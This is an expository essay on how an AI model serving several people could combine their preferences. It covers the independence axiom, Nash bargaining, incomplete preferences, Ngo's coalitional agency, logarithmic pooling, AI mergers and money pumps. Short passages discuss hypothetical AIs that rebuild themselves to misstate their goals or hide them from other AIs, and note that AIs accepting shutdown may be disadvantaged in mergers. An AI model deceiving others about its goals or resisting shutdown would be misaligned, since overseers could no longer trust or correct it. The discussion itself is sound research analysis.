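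Before the offers begin, David and John can sign a contract in which each gives up one of these vetoes with some probability. They choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. Suppose the contract moves 10 percentage points of probability from mushroom to anchovy, and another 10 from anchovy to pepperoni. David gains 0.2 from the first change and loses 0.1 from the second, while John loses 0.1 from the first and gains 0.2 from the second, so each gains 0.1 overall.

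Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is available whenever one option is better than another and a third can't be compared with either. Ann and Ben are an example because the toss is better than C, and A can't be compared with either. If no such cases remain, the options fall into tiers, and numbering the tiers gives a utility function. Sub-agents should therefore keep signing contracts until the committee has a complete ranking.

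Even if this is right, it doesn't establish the independence axiom, because numbering the tiers ranks only sure options, as in consumer theory, and not lotteries. And as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge, choosing among the possible contracts is a bargaining problem, so Ann and Ben would still need something like the sum or the product to decide which one to sign.

The contract may also be hard to reach. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the sub-agents have the same beliefs about which offers will come. People also often know things about their own preferences that others don't. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each privately know what a good is worth to them, no voluntary procedure without outside subsidies can generally guarantee every trade that would benefit both.

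The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a more basic objection in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*. He argued that the committee loses out because its members look only at the current offer. He suggested another rule, which he called Caprice, that forbids a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good for every sub-agent and better for at least one. The committee may choose arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI systems safer, by training them to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later. That lack of preference might not last if capable systems always completed their preferences.

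Suppose John and David can get pepperoni only by swapping mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. If they know this, under Caprice they may not keep the mushroom pizza. They don't have to permanently give up a veto or decide whether anchovy is better than pepperoni. Thornley added that a committee that doesn't look ahead won't know what it has missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences either.

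Wentworth answered that a committee that plans ahead may still not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley responded by treating an uncertain future trade as part of a lottery. Suppose there is a 50% chance that John and David can later swap anchovy for pepperoni, and that they would do so. Accepting anchovy now is then worth 2.5 to David and 2 to John, while mushroom is worth 1 to David and 2 to John, so Caprice requires them to accept. If the chance is only 40%, accepting is worth 1.8 to John, so they may accept or refuse.

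Thornley's rule seems to refute the claim that a committee can avoid waste only by completing its ranking. He conceded a narrower version, in which a designer who can plan ahead sets the preferences of a system that can't. Even then, the designer needs to know which opportunities are more likely. Suppose the system picks X with probability p and Y otherwise. If it is equally likely that picking X will forfeit a better version of X or that picking Y will forfeit a better version of Y, the chance of a mistake is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever the value of p.

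### Avoiding waste without a complete ranking

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a formal version of Thornley's reply. It builds on a rule from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), in which Bradley argues that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. The rule first removes every option that is worse than another, then every option exactly as good as a removed one.

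Petersen extends this to plans made over time. At each stage, the decision-maker considers the plans that are still acceptable and excludes any that were worse than another of them at an earlier stage. He proves that someone who plans ahead in this way never chooses a plan when a strictly better one is available, even under uncertainty. They may later regret a choice if options they hadn't imagined appear, but so may someone with complete preferences.

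Petersen then asks whether such a decision-maker would gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. He compares it to a mule that can't rank hay and water. Once the mule sets off toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay. He also proves, under some assumptions, that unforeseen new options can remove only a limited amount of the decision-maker's freedom to choose arbitrarily. If the options fall into separate classes and can be compared only within each class, it can still choose arbitrarily among at least one option from every class.

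In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that this defines the problem away. The decision-maker picks one of many acceptable plans at the start, then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit that plan. For someone who wants an AI system to accept being shut down, the system's behavior matters more than which other plans it could have chosen.

The same objection applies to an assistant that serves several people. An assistant that always picks A meets all of Petersen's conditions, because no available plan is better for both Ann and Ben. The assistant was also permitted to pick B, but that doesn't help Ben. Petersen shows that incomplete preferences needn't be wasteful, but fairness requires a further rule for choosing between acceptable plans.

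### Coalitions and procedures

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, proposes that the further rule be a procedure that gives each member some control. In *Coalitional agency* (2024), he pictures an agent's goals as sub-agents that bargain and keep some influence as the agent becomes more capable. He cites Garrabrant's case against the independence axiom as a major influence.

Ngo developed the idea further in 2025, using an example in which Alice and Bob each have utility proportional to how much cake they get. If they merge into an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, it gives Alice all the cake, gives Bob all of it, or doesn't care how the cake is divided. In the last case, the smallest incentive would make the agent give everything to one person. Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide whose utility to maximize, but the loser would then want to back out.

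People whose utility really is proportional to cake might be happy with such a merger. Suppose the merged agent can give either ten cakes to one of them or eleven to the other, and each is equally likely to be the one who could get eleven. Always giving that person the eleven cakes provides 5.5 each in expectation, while always splitting ten equally provides only 5. Ngo accepts this reply but thinks it depends on unrealistically good bargaining. There is also an argument that any efficient merger must maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities, which would count against his proposal even if the cake example were convincing.

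His stronger argument is that members can gain by misstating their utilities. To compute a weighted sum, the group has to know those utilities, and often the only way to learn them is to ask. With equal weights, Ben can get B chosen by claiming that it is worth 1.1 to him instead of 0.9. Ann can then claim that A is worth 1.2. Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 prevents this kind of exaggeration, but Ben can still misstate how much he would like a compromise.

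Ngo suggests instead that one person cut the cake and the other choose a piece. If Ann cuts it into two pieces that she values equally, she gets half of its value to her whichever piece Ben prefers and takes. Neither has to report a utility or trust what the other says.

Ngo slightly overstates the case in describing this procedure as one that each participant does best by following. Suppose half of the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla. Ann, who cuts, likes only chocolate, while Ben cares only about size. If Ann knows Ben's preference, she can put nearly all the chocolate in a slightly smaller piece and let Ben take the larger one. Cutting the cake into pieces she values equally guarantees her half of its value to her, but she can sometimes get more by cutting unequally.

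It also can't divide A and B, because each option must be chosen whole. For disagreements about values, Ngo suggests a random ballot, which draws one vote at random and carries it out. Ann and Ben would then each have a 50% chance of getting their way, as in the coin toss. Since a person's vote matters only if it is drawn, nobody gains by voting for anything but their favorite.

A random ballot, however, ignores good compromises. Suppose C were worth 0.8 to both Ann and Ben. They would still vote for A and B, and would expect only 0.5 and 0.45, so the procedure would violate the ex ante Pareto principle. They could avoid this by agreeing on C beforehand, but they would have to bargain, which would again give each of them a reason to misrepresent how much they like C.

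Ngo prefers that agents bargain over procedures rather than results, because nobody can foresee every decision a merged agent will face. He suggests that the merged agent's parts might use prediction markets to form beliefs, auctions to choose actions, and votes to settle values. He calls this work vague and tentative, and has not proved that bargaining agents would arrive at such a system.

### Is a procedure a preference?

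Critics of geometric rationality object that voting rules, contracts and bargaining rules are not preferences. People may have good reasons to use an inefficient rule, such as preventing lies or saving time. On this view, we should judge such a rule as an institution. If a court draws lots to choose jurors, it would be odd to infer that the court likes risk, or that expected utility theory is wrong about rational preference.

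This is right about cutting and choosing, whose result depends on who cuts and what they know. The procedure need not maximize any ranking of cake divisions. Ngo accepts that a decision procedure may have no beliefs or goals of its own. But the distinction is less clear for Nash's rule. By Peters and Wakker's theorem, its choices for two people maximize a ranking, so an observer who saw only those choices could describe them as the preferences of a single decision-maker.

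The independence axiom applies to preferences, so if the assistant's rule is merely a procedure, violating the axiom is not a sign of irrationality. But Harsanyi's theorem then doesn't apply either, because it assumes that the group has preferences that satisfy the axiom. Calling the rule a procedure doesn't settle how to treat Ann and Ben, and any procedure still needs a defense on grounds such as fairness, efficiency or resistance to lying.

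### Agents as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, develop a mathematical model of how sub-agents might combine inside a neural network. They represent each agent by a probability distribution over outcomes. An agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, so it favors the outcomes it considers likely. They chose this utility because training a language model on text amounts to maximizing the expected log-probability of the text.

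To combine agents with distributions P₁, …, Pₙ and weights β₁, …, βₙ that add up to 1, they use weighted logarithmic pooling:

P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ.

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1. The simpler alternative, linear pooling, takes a weighted average of the probabilities:

P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + β₂P₂(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o).

Logarithmic pooling is closer to Harsanyi's sum than to Nash's product, although it is written as a product. The logarithm of that product is β₁ log P₁(o) + … + βₙ log Pₙ(o), a weighted sum of the agents' utilities for outcome o. The combined agent gives every outcome some probability, and more to outcomes with larger sums, rather than always choosing the outcome with the largest sum.

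Lee and colleagues ask when every agent does strictly better under the combined distribution than under its own. Agent i's gain is

E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ],

where the first expectation uses the combined distribution and the second uses the agent's own. They prove that with linear pooling, the agents can never all gain. Linear pooling is equivalent to picking one agent at random and letting it decide, so an agent may end up with another's least welcome choices. Logarithmic pooling can benefit everyone, but only if there are at least three outcomes.

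With two outcomes, suppose an agent gives the first outcome probability x and the combined distribution gives it p. The agent's gain is then

(p − x) × log(x/(1 − x)).

The combined probability always lies between those of the two agents. If they start at 60% and 80%, for example, the first agent gains because its favorite becomes more likely, but the second loses for the opposite reason. If they start at 20% and 80%, pooling makes each agent's favorite less likely, so both lose.

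A third outcome allows two agents to share a favorite and disagree about the rest. In this example, the weights are equal:

| | Shared favorite | Agent 1's second choice | Agent 2's second choice | Agent 1's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | 90% | 8% | 2% | −0.375 |
| Agent 2 alone | 90% | 2% | 8% | −0.458 |
| Linear pool | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.417 |
| Logarithmic pool | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% | −0.360 |

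Agent 2's results are symmetric to Agent 1's. Logarithmic pooling reduces the probability of outcomes that either agent considers unlikely, which makes the shared favorite more likely, so both agents gain.

The test is demanding because it compares joining the group with having one's own way. In Nash's problem, the alternative to agreement is the disagreement point, and a coin toss between A and B can easily benefit both people. Under this test, two agents that mostly want opposite things always lose by combining. Lee and colleagues also prove that for some sets of agents, no choice of weights benefits everyone. Even when an agent gains from joining a group, one of its own sub-agents may lose.

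The model doesn't provide an easy way to detect sub-agents. Any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as the logarithmic pool of any number of different distributions, so being able to decompose a language model this way is no evidence that the parts exist separately inside it. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models contain several competing sets of preferences.

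The application to language models concerns the "Waluigi effect", named after a villain in the Mario video games. Some users have reported that training a chatbot to be helpful makes it easier to elicit the opposite character. Suppose that, in the model, training raises the weight of a friendly component, "Luigi", but keeps overall behavior close to what it was. If Luigi's increase is large enough compared with the permitted change in behavior, and the other components that point in Luigi's direction keep their weights, then at least one opposing component must gain weight to offset Luigi's greater influence.

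Lee and colleagues also prove that bringing out the opposing component and then suppressing it can reduce the probability of bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone, for the same small change in the overall distribution. These are approximate results about a probability model. Lee and colleagues present them as a theoretical baseline and don't claim to identify Luigi or Waluigi in any particular network. The results suggest an experiment but are weak grounds for changing how developers train a chatbot.

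### Norms instead of aggregated preferences

All of these approaches start from people's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that this is a mistake, and that AI systems should instead follow norms suited to their social roles, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would follow the standards of a good assistant rather than try to maximize the satisfaction of anyone's preferences.

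Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to relying on preferences partly because people construct them from reasons and values, often only when asked. Someone who ranks two chatbot answers may be judging which is more polite, or which better follows a set of instructions, and neither judgment reveals what they want all things considered. People may also have values they can't place on a single scale, so their preferences may be incomplete. The researchers therefore deny that rational agents must maximize expected utility, and suggest building systems whose preferences are coherent within a limited task.

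They argue against aggregation because a total of stated preferences may not match people's welfare, or what is morally acceptable. They add that computing the best option for everyone is intractable, and that people have reasons to misreport what they want. They also think a single ranking for all of humanity fits poorly with the many ways people use AI. They would rather have many systems, each following norms that the relevant people have agreed on.

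For Ann and Ben, a suitable norm might be to toss a coin whenever two people have equal claims to something they can't share. The assistant would then give each a chance, as Diamond wanted, without measuring their utilities or ranking the toss above A. The norm could also exclude unacceptable preferences, such as a wish to see the other person lose. A weighted sum would count that wish like any other unless someone removed it first.

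But people disagree about norms too. Ann may favor giving things to whoever benefits most, while Ben favors a lottery, and they would need some way to choose between these rules. They may agree more easily on a norm than on a single case, because a norm covers many future cases and neither person knows who will benefit in each one. But if Ann can predict that she will usually benefit more, she has as much reason to bargain over the norm as over the prize. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a broad research agenda, not as a decisive argument for any one thesis. Their best point against aggregation is that it discards people's reasons, which Ann and Ben could discuss and revise before deciding on a rule. If they still disagree, they will need a vote, a bargain or a coin toss.

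## Does efficiency force a fixed weighted sum?

Neither Ann nor Ben should accept a result if another available one is better for both, whether they vote, bargain or toss a coin. This efficiency requirement is the basis of the strongest argument that agents who merge will become an expected utility maximizer. The argument assumes only that the group can use lotteries and ends up on the Pareto frontier, whereas Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group obeys the expected utility axioms.

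### A weighted sum for every efficient point

Lotteries make the set of feasible utility pairs convex. Take any point x on its frontier. The pairs that both people prefer to x fill the region above and to the right of it, and none of them is feasible. That region is convex too, and a straight line can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap. Some line through x therefore has all the feasible pairs on one side and all the pairs that both people prefer to x on the other. Such a line can't slope upward, so its equation is

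w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ = k,

where neither weight is negative. No feasible pair has a higher weighted sum than x. The same argument works for larger groups, with a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent in place of the line. If there are finitely many options, the weights can all be positive.

The shape of the frontier determines how much freedom this leaves in the weights. If option C were worth 0.8 to both Ann and Ben, it would be a corner of the frontier, and any ratio of Ann's weight to Ben's between 1:8 and 4:1 would make C the single best choice. On a smooth curve, exactly one ratio supports each point. With the original numbers, the frontier is the straight line from A to B, and the only ratio that supports the fair toss is 0.9:1, at which every lottery between A and B ties.

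The computer scientist Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir asked why two agents on a flat stretch wouldn't agree to the weights that match it. A maximizer with those weights would be indifferent between all the points on the stretch, but Ann and Ben are not. It could give Ann everything, so Ben would have no reason to agree to them.

Ann and Ben can solve this by tossing a coin to decide between weights of 1:1, which select A, and 0.5:1, which select B. The toss gives them the prospects they wanted, (0.5, 0.45), and whichever maximizer they then build obeys the independence axiom. In one minor technical case, where a flat stretch runs smoothly into a curve at each end, no weights single out the stretch's endpoints, so the maximizer also needs a tie-breaking rule, such as favoring Ann.

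### Paperclips and staples

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, at first expected AI systems to merge in this way. In *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), a message to a mailing list, Dai used two companies as an analogy for two AIs that want to cooperate. Companies that trade must bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Companies that merge avoid some of these costs but must keep paying to make their managers and staff work toward the owners' goals.

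AIs could avoid both kinds of cost by building a third AI to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, then giving it everything they own. They would need to check the new AI only once, during construction, which Dai thought much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. A society of AIs might therefore merge into one. AIs that couldn't merge but could modify themselves might all adopt the same combined utility function and have a trusted third party check that they had. Dai noted that this process might stop when two groups remained, since no third party would be left.

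Less than two months later, Dai (2008) presented a counterexample in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. One AI wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its own item, and 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, but they can both fail, either by fighting a destructive war or by each converting half of the universe. They can therefore gain from cooperating.

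If they build an AI that adds their utilities, it will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny. An AI that knows beforehand that its own goal is the less likely one will refuse to merge. Dai thought each AI would agree only if its goal had close to a 50% chance of success after the merger. But an expected utility maximizer can't rank a 50–50 chance of the two goals above both certainties. Dai concluded that we shouldn't expect AIs to be constrained by standard decision theory, which seems to have been made for individuals rather than groups. (A second example in the same message, about a locked safe, depends on the AIs having different beliefs.)

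The 50% figure is higher than necessary, since each AI should accept any merger that gives it a better chance than a war would. The argument still works, because choosing either goal for certain leaves one AI with nothing.

The AIs can toss a trusted coin and build a new AI that maximizes the winner's goal, as in the similar example raised against the essay on CEV. They should hand over their resources before the toss, because the loser could otherwise refuse to give up its share. If the new AI would have a 95% chance of success if built for paperclips and 93% if built for staples, a fair toss would give the original AIs 47.5% and 46.5% chances of achieving their goals.

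This answers Dai's example as an argument about the merged AI, which never has to prefer a lottery to both of its results. But the example still shows that the two original AIs can't reach the agreement that creates the merged AI by fixing one pair of weights and maximizing the sum. They need the coin toss, and the weighted sum for the toss is never higher than for the better of its two results.

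The example's need for a coin also depends on the 60% threshold, which makes compromise worthless to both AIs. If each AI's utility were the square root of its share of the universe, an even split would be worth about 0.71 to each, while tossing a coin for the whole would have an expected value of 0.5. A maximizer with equal weights would then strictly prefer the split. Most agents probably have some goals on which they can compromise like this.

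The AIs may also not know which goal will turn out to be easier. Suppose one goal will have a 95% chance of success and the other 75%, and each AI thinks its own is equally likely to be either. An agent that maximizes an equally weighted sum will pursue the easier goal, which gives each AI a 47.5% chance. Choosing a goal by coin toss now would give each only 42.5%, so both should prefer the weighted sum.

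### Where the weights come from

Efficiency guarantees that every point on the frontier has weights that support it, but it doesn't determine which point to choose. Ann will argue for weights that select A, and Ben for weights that select B. They could settle this by using a bargaining rule to choose the point and then calculating its weights.

Under the product rule, each person's weight is proportional to 1 divided by their gain. To see why, let g₁ and g₂ be the gains at the chosen point. A small change that adds e₁ to Ann's gain and e₂ to Ben's changes the product by a fraction of about

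e₁/g₁ + e₂/g₂.

Where the product is largest, no feasible change can make this positive, so the chosen point also maximizes U₁/g₁ + U₂/g₂ with g₁ and g₂ held fixed. For the fair toss, the gains are 0.5 and 0.45, so the weights are 2 and 2.22. Their ratio is 0.9:1, which matches the line from A to B.

Rachmilevitch, in *The Nash bargaining solution* (2023), uses the same condition to study how two people divide a pie. For example, suppose Ann's utility is the square root of her share and Ben's is the fourth root of his. The product rule gives Ann two-thirds of the pie, which makes her utility 0.82 and Ben's 0.76. The supporting weights favor Ben by about 7% because he gains less utility. Maximizing the equally weighted sum of utilities would give Ann 69%, and equalizing the utilities would give her 62%. For two people, the product rule always gives a share between these two. Rachmilevitch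 shows that with three people it can give someone more than either of the other rules.

In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, Shapley (1967) argued that negotiators compare utilities for two purposes, to make the total as large as possible and to share it equitably. The product rule serves both purposes once the weights above have rescaled everyone's gain to 1. Rachmilevitch credits Shapley with showing that no other rule does so without depending on the original units. But nobody can calculate these weights until they know the gains from the bargain Ann and Ben have found, so the weights give them no independent reason to accept it.

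### One bargain or many

Weights that depend on gains change when the options change. Suppose the assistant will face one of two menus:

- Menu 1 contains A and B, with the original numbers.
- Menu 2 contains A and B′, a worse version of B that is worth only 0.45 to Ben.

Failing to agree is still worth 0 to both. If Ann and Ben wait to see the menu and then apply the product rule, they toss a fair coin whichever menu they get. The supporting weights, Ann's to Ben's, are 0.9:1 in menu 1 and 0.45:1 in menu 2. Ben's relative weight doubles because his prize is worth half as much in menu 2.

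If the two menus are equally likely, Ben expects the average of 0.45 and 0.225, which is 0.3375. Ann and Ben can do better by bargaining once over a policy, before they know which menu will come up:

| | Menu 1 | Menu 2 | Ann expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bargains | Toss | Toss | 0.5 | 0.3375 |
| One bargain over the policy | B | A | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Under the policy, Ann trades her half chance in menu 1 for Ben's half chance in menu 2. Her prize is worth the same in both menus, so the trade leaves her no better or worse off, while Ben gets a better prize with the same overall probability. This policy has the largest product of expected gains of all policies.

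A single pair of weights supports both choices. With weights of 0.7 for Ann and 1 for Ben, A scores 0.7 in either menu, which is less than B's 0.9 but more than B′'s 0.45. Any ratio between 0.45:1 and 0.9:1 gives the same choices. A policy's expected weighted sum is the average of its weighted sums in the separate menus, so a policy can maximize it only by maximizing the same weighted sum in every menu. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* states that when a system's principals assign the same probabilities, a Pareto optimal policy maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

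Uncertainty about the menu replaces the coin here, but it can't always. If menu 1 had a 90% chance, always choosing B from it would leave Ann with an expected utility of only 0.1. The product rule over policies would then choose A in menu 2 and give A about a 44% chance in menu 1, for expected utilities of 0.5 for Ann and 0.45 for Ben. Ann and Ben could still toss one weighted coin at the start and build a maximizer with fixed weights, so no later decision would need a coin.

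Whether efficiency leads to a fixed weighted sum depends largely on when the group bargains. A group that bargains once over policies needs the product rule only at the start, and can hand its later decisions to an ordinary expected utility maximizer. The product rule still violates the independence axiom when it ranks the policies. A group that applies the rule again at each decision will keep violating the axiom and may miss opportunities that everyone would have liked to use.

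### Who gains from bargaining early?

Ann has no incentive to sign the policy in the table, because she expects 0.5 with or without it. If the alternative to bargaining now is bargaining later, the disagreement point should arguably be what each person expects from waiting, which is 0.5 for Ann and 0.3375 for Ben. With that baseline, the product rule selects A in menu 2 and gives A a 12.5% chance in menu 1. Ann then expects about 0.56 and Ben about 0.39, so both gain.

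In other cases, bargaining early only moves utility from one person to the other. Suppose menu 2 instead has a single option, worth 0.9 to Ann and 0.1 to Ben. If they wait, they toss a coin in menu 1 and take the only option in menu 2, so their prospects are (0.7, 0.275). If they bargain over the policy, again with a baseline of 0, Ann gets only an 11% chance of her preferred option in menu 1 under the product rule, which compensates Ben for his bad luck in menu 2. Their prospects become about (0.5, 0.45). Both results are efficient and are supported by the same weights, 0.9:1, but Ann will prefer to wait and Ben will prefer to bargain early.

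Maximin avoids disputes of this kind because it satisfies Myerson's concavity condition. In one of his examples, two people would rather toss a fair coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10), for an expected 5 each, than take (4, 4). Prettenthaler (2008), in *Catastrophic Risk and Egalitarian Principles for Risk Transfer Mechanisms*, doubts that any true egalitarian would call the result of that toss equitable.

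Prettenthaler's own example shows how hard it can be to keep to an early agreement. A society of two people faces a 5% risk of disaster. Under one building policy, their utilities are (500, 1,000) in normal times and (1,000, 400) after a disaster, when the society can choose to equalize them at (500, 500). Planning never to equalize gives expected utilities of (525, 970), while planning to equalize after a disaster gives (500, 975). Under maximin, which maximizes the lower of the two utilities, the society prefers the first plan, since 525 is more than 500. But if the disaster happens, it prefers to equalize, since 500 is more than 400. A society that maximizes the sum of utilities keeps to the first plan, which has the higher total both before and after the disaster.

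The society can avoid changing its mind by using the expected-minimum rule instead, but Prettenthaler points out that it must then override people's preferences about risk.

### Unforeseen cases, trust and private information

Ngo accepts the geometry but thinks realistic agents can rarely reach such a bargain. His first objection is that they can't foresee every situation. Fixed weights give an answer even in situations nobody imagined, but that answer may be very one-sided. If Ann agrees to weights of 0.7:1 because she expects menu 2 half the time, and menu 2 never comes up, the assistant will choose B every time and she will get nothing. Tossing a coin at each decision would have wasted some value but protected her from this mistake. For people who are unsure what they will face, that protection may be worth the lost value.

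His second objection concerns trust. Ngo compares a merger to a marriage. If each partner makes some of the decisions, they will sometimes act inconsistently, which is inefficient. They could avoid this by letting one partner decide everything while giving weight to the other's interests. But a partner with that much power would no longer have a reason to use it fairly. Ngo thinks people therefore keep some power for themselves and accept some inefficiency, as democratic countries do when their parties compete.

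One reply is that AIs, unlike people, could create a trustworthy agent. Tim Freeman suggested that an AI could prove what code it runs by agreeing to be replaced. Both sides watch a new AI being built to run the stated code, and the old one then shuts down and hands over its resources. This is harder to fake than simply handing over a copy of its code, which might not match what the AI really runs.

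Ngo answers that seeing the code helps only if it contains an explicit utility function. Two AIs whose goals are inside neural networks that nobody can interpret could watch each other's reconstruction and still not know which utilities to add. Commitments raise a similar problem. In *Lean-Verified Handshake*, Ondras argues that agents based on language models can't use existing mechanisms for binding agents to cooperate, because these either require agents to read each other's source code or are purely theoretical. Ondras instead proposes that all the agents act through a computer-checked program that makes their commitments binding. Such a program could help Ann's and Ben's agents keep a bargain, but it wouldn't reveal their utilities to each other.

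Ngo also points out that joint construction might reward an AI for lying about what it wants. An AI that claims it will be furious without more cake could rebuild itself to make the claim true, and then demand a larger share. To remove this incentive, the merger would have to use each AI's original utility function, perhaps reconstructed from records of its training. A superintelligent AI might be able to infer another's goals from such evidence, but Ngo doubts this because the other AI may be just as good at hiding its own. AIs might also learn to reveal their internals to each other verifiably, each agreeing to do so only if the other does. They would then have a reason to give up deception, since both could reach a better bargain.

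Sudhir objects that Ngo confuses a group's results with the mechanism that produces them. One can recommend maximizing a weighted sum without recommending that people be asked for their utilities. A perfectly competitive market with no transaction costs and no private information reaches an efficient result, which therefore maximizes some weighted sum, even though no trader reports a utility. In Sudhir's view, frictions inside a group make it less like a single agent.

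The distinction is right, but the market example assumes that nobody has the private information Ngo is worried about. When people know things that others don't, the best procedure they can use may fall short of the frontier they could reach if everyone were honest. A weaker version of the efficiency argument still holds. If the group can toss a coin between procedures, the set of prospects that its procedures can offer is convex, so an efficient procedure still has the highest weighted sum among those available. But this applies to the choice of procedure. In a particular decision, the procedure may produce a result that has a lower weighted sum, with the same weights, than another option, as when a buyer and a seller miss a worthwhile trade because each is bluffing. An observer who saw only the group's decisions might therefore find no weights that fit them.

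*Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that if AIs could easily merge their utility functions, they wouldn't need laws to keep peace among themselves, so humans couldn't count on sharing the protection of such laws. It adds that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it might be unable to merge with one that doesn't, which would put the safer design at a disadvantage.

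Easy mergers might also reward agents for having simple goals. Ngo compares this with companies, which can merge partly because they share the aim of increasing shareholder value. He also cites the royal marriages that united Spain, where the interests of two monarchs stood in for those of whole countries. An agent with complicated or unsettled values might rush to simplify them so it can join a powerful coalition. Ngo is fairly optimistic that agents can avoid this, because few would want their goals simplified, which gives them a shared reason to limit this competition.

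## Can a group that violates independence be exploited?

A group that reapplies the product rule at each decision may reverse its own plans. The usual argument that this is irrational involves a money pump, a series of trades that the group would accept one by one but that would leave it paying for something it could have had for free. Garrabrant answers this argument with the example of a married couple, Alice and Bob, choosing where to live.

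### Atlanta, Boston or California

Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob may also get a job in California, which he would like best and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but the following numbers produce the pattern he describes. Each gets a utility of 0 if they fail to agree.

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
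| Boston | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| California | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |

If Atlanta and Boston are the only options, the product rule picks Boston. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that Bob will get the job offer next week, in which case the couple will move to California. They need a plan for what to do otherwise:

| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.353 |
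| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.294 |

They choose the plan with Atlanta. Bob's prospects are good under either plan, so giving the remaining 20% to Alice raises the product more than giving it to Bob. This violates the independence axiom, because mixing Atlanta and Boston with the same chance of California reverses the group's ranking of the two. With these utilities, the ranking reverses whenever the chance of an offer is above 18.75%.

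Letting the couple choose between the two cities by lottery wouldn't remove the conflict. If Atlanta and Boston are the only options, the best lottery under the product rule gives Atlanta a 39% chance. In a plan made before the news, the best lottery gives Atlanta a 100% chance.

### How to take their money

Suppose the offer doesn't come. The couple now compares only Atlanta and Boston, and someone charges them a penny to switch to Boston. If the fee lowers each one's utility by 0.01, Boston still scores 0.29 × 0.89 = 0.258, compared with 0.18 for Atlanta, so they pay. They could have had Boston for free by choosing the other plan at the start.

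That isn't yet a convincing case of exploitation, because the couple didn't want the other plan at the start. *On The Independence Axiom* describes a worse sequence, with two payments. The couple begins with the Boston plan. Before the news, they pay 0.01 each to change to the Atlanta plan, which scores 0.41 × 0.83 = 0.340 after the fee. If the offer fails, they pay again to change back. They end up in California or Boston, as they would have under their original plan, having paid at least once for nothing.

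A couple that thinks ahead would refuse the first trade, since they know they would later undo it. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice, which means predicting one's own later choices and planning around them. But the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes a pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that works against sophisticated choosers too. For Alice and Bob, it would go as follows:

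1. They start with the plan of California if possible, otherwise Atlanta.
2. Before the news, someone offers to make this plan binding for a fee.
3. If they decline and the job offer fails, they will get a free chance to switch to Boston.

Alice and Bob know they would take the free switch, so if they decline to pay the fee, they will end up with the Boston plan, which scores 0.294. They would therefore rather pay, up to about 0.049 each. Yet they could have kept the Atlanta plan for free by turning down both offers. *On The Independence Axiom* originally claimed that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps, but it now includes a correction, added after Thornley pointed out that they can still end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

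Ann and Ben's assistant has a more basic problem. Suppose it tosses the coin and Ann wins. Under the product rule, giving Ann the prize now scores 0, while tossing again scores 0.225. The assistant therefore tosses again, and it does the same after every later toss, so neither Ann nor Ben ever gets the prize.

### What the pump assumes

In 1988, Peter Hammond showed that two properties of choices made over time together imply the independence axiom. One is dynamic consistency, which means carrying out the plan one made before the uncertainty was resolved. The other is consequentialism, which in decision theory means that a choice depends only on what can still happen. The argument also assumes that a plan is exactly as good as a lottery that gives the same results with the same probabilities. Bradley and Stefánsson (2025) call this assumption reduction in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic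 Consistency*.

A couple that violates independence must therefore give up at least one of the three. If they give up dynamic consistency, they will keep changing their plans, and others can charge them for it. If they give up consequentialism, they can keep to the Atlanta plan and refuse every trade that would undo it.

### Keeping to the plan

Garrabrant answers that after the offer fails, the couple does not want to switch to Boston. Bob did very well in the possible worlds where the offer came, so he can accept a worse result in this one. Garrabrant calls such a couple updateless, meaning that they choose the policy that looked best before the news and still care about possibilities that the news has ruled out.

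Updateless decision theory grew partly out of Dai's 2009 point that uncertainty about one's own place in the world doesn't fit the independence axiom. Being updateless can protect a group from exploitation if it violates independence, but it isn't a reason to violate it. An updateless group can still satisfy the axiom. For example, if Alice and Bob added their utilities with fixed weights, they would rank Atlanta and Boston the same way before and after the news.

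Edward McClennen's 1990 theory of resolute choice gives the same result without appealing to other possible worlds. A resolute chooser looks at all the decisions that might arise, adopts the best overall plan and carries it out without reconsidering.

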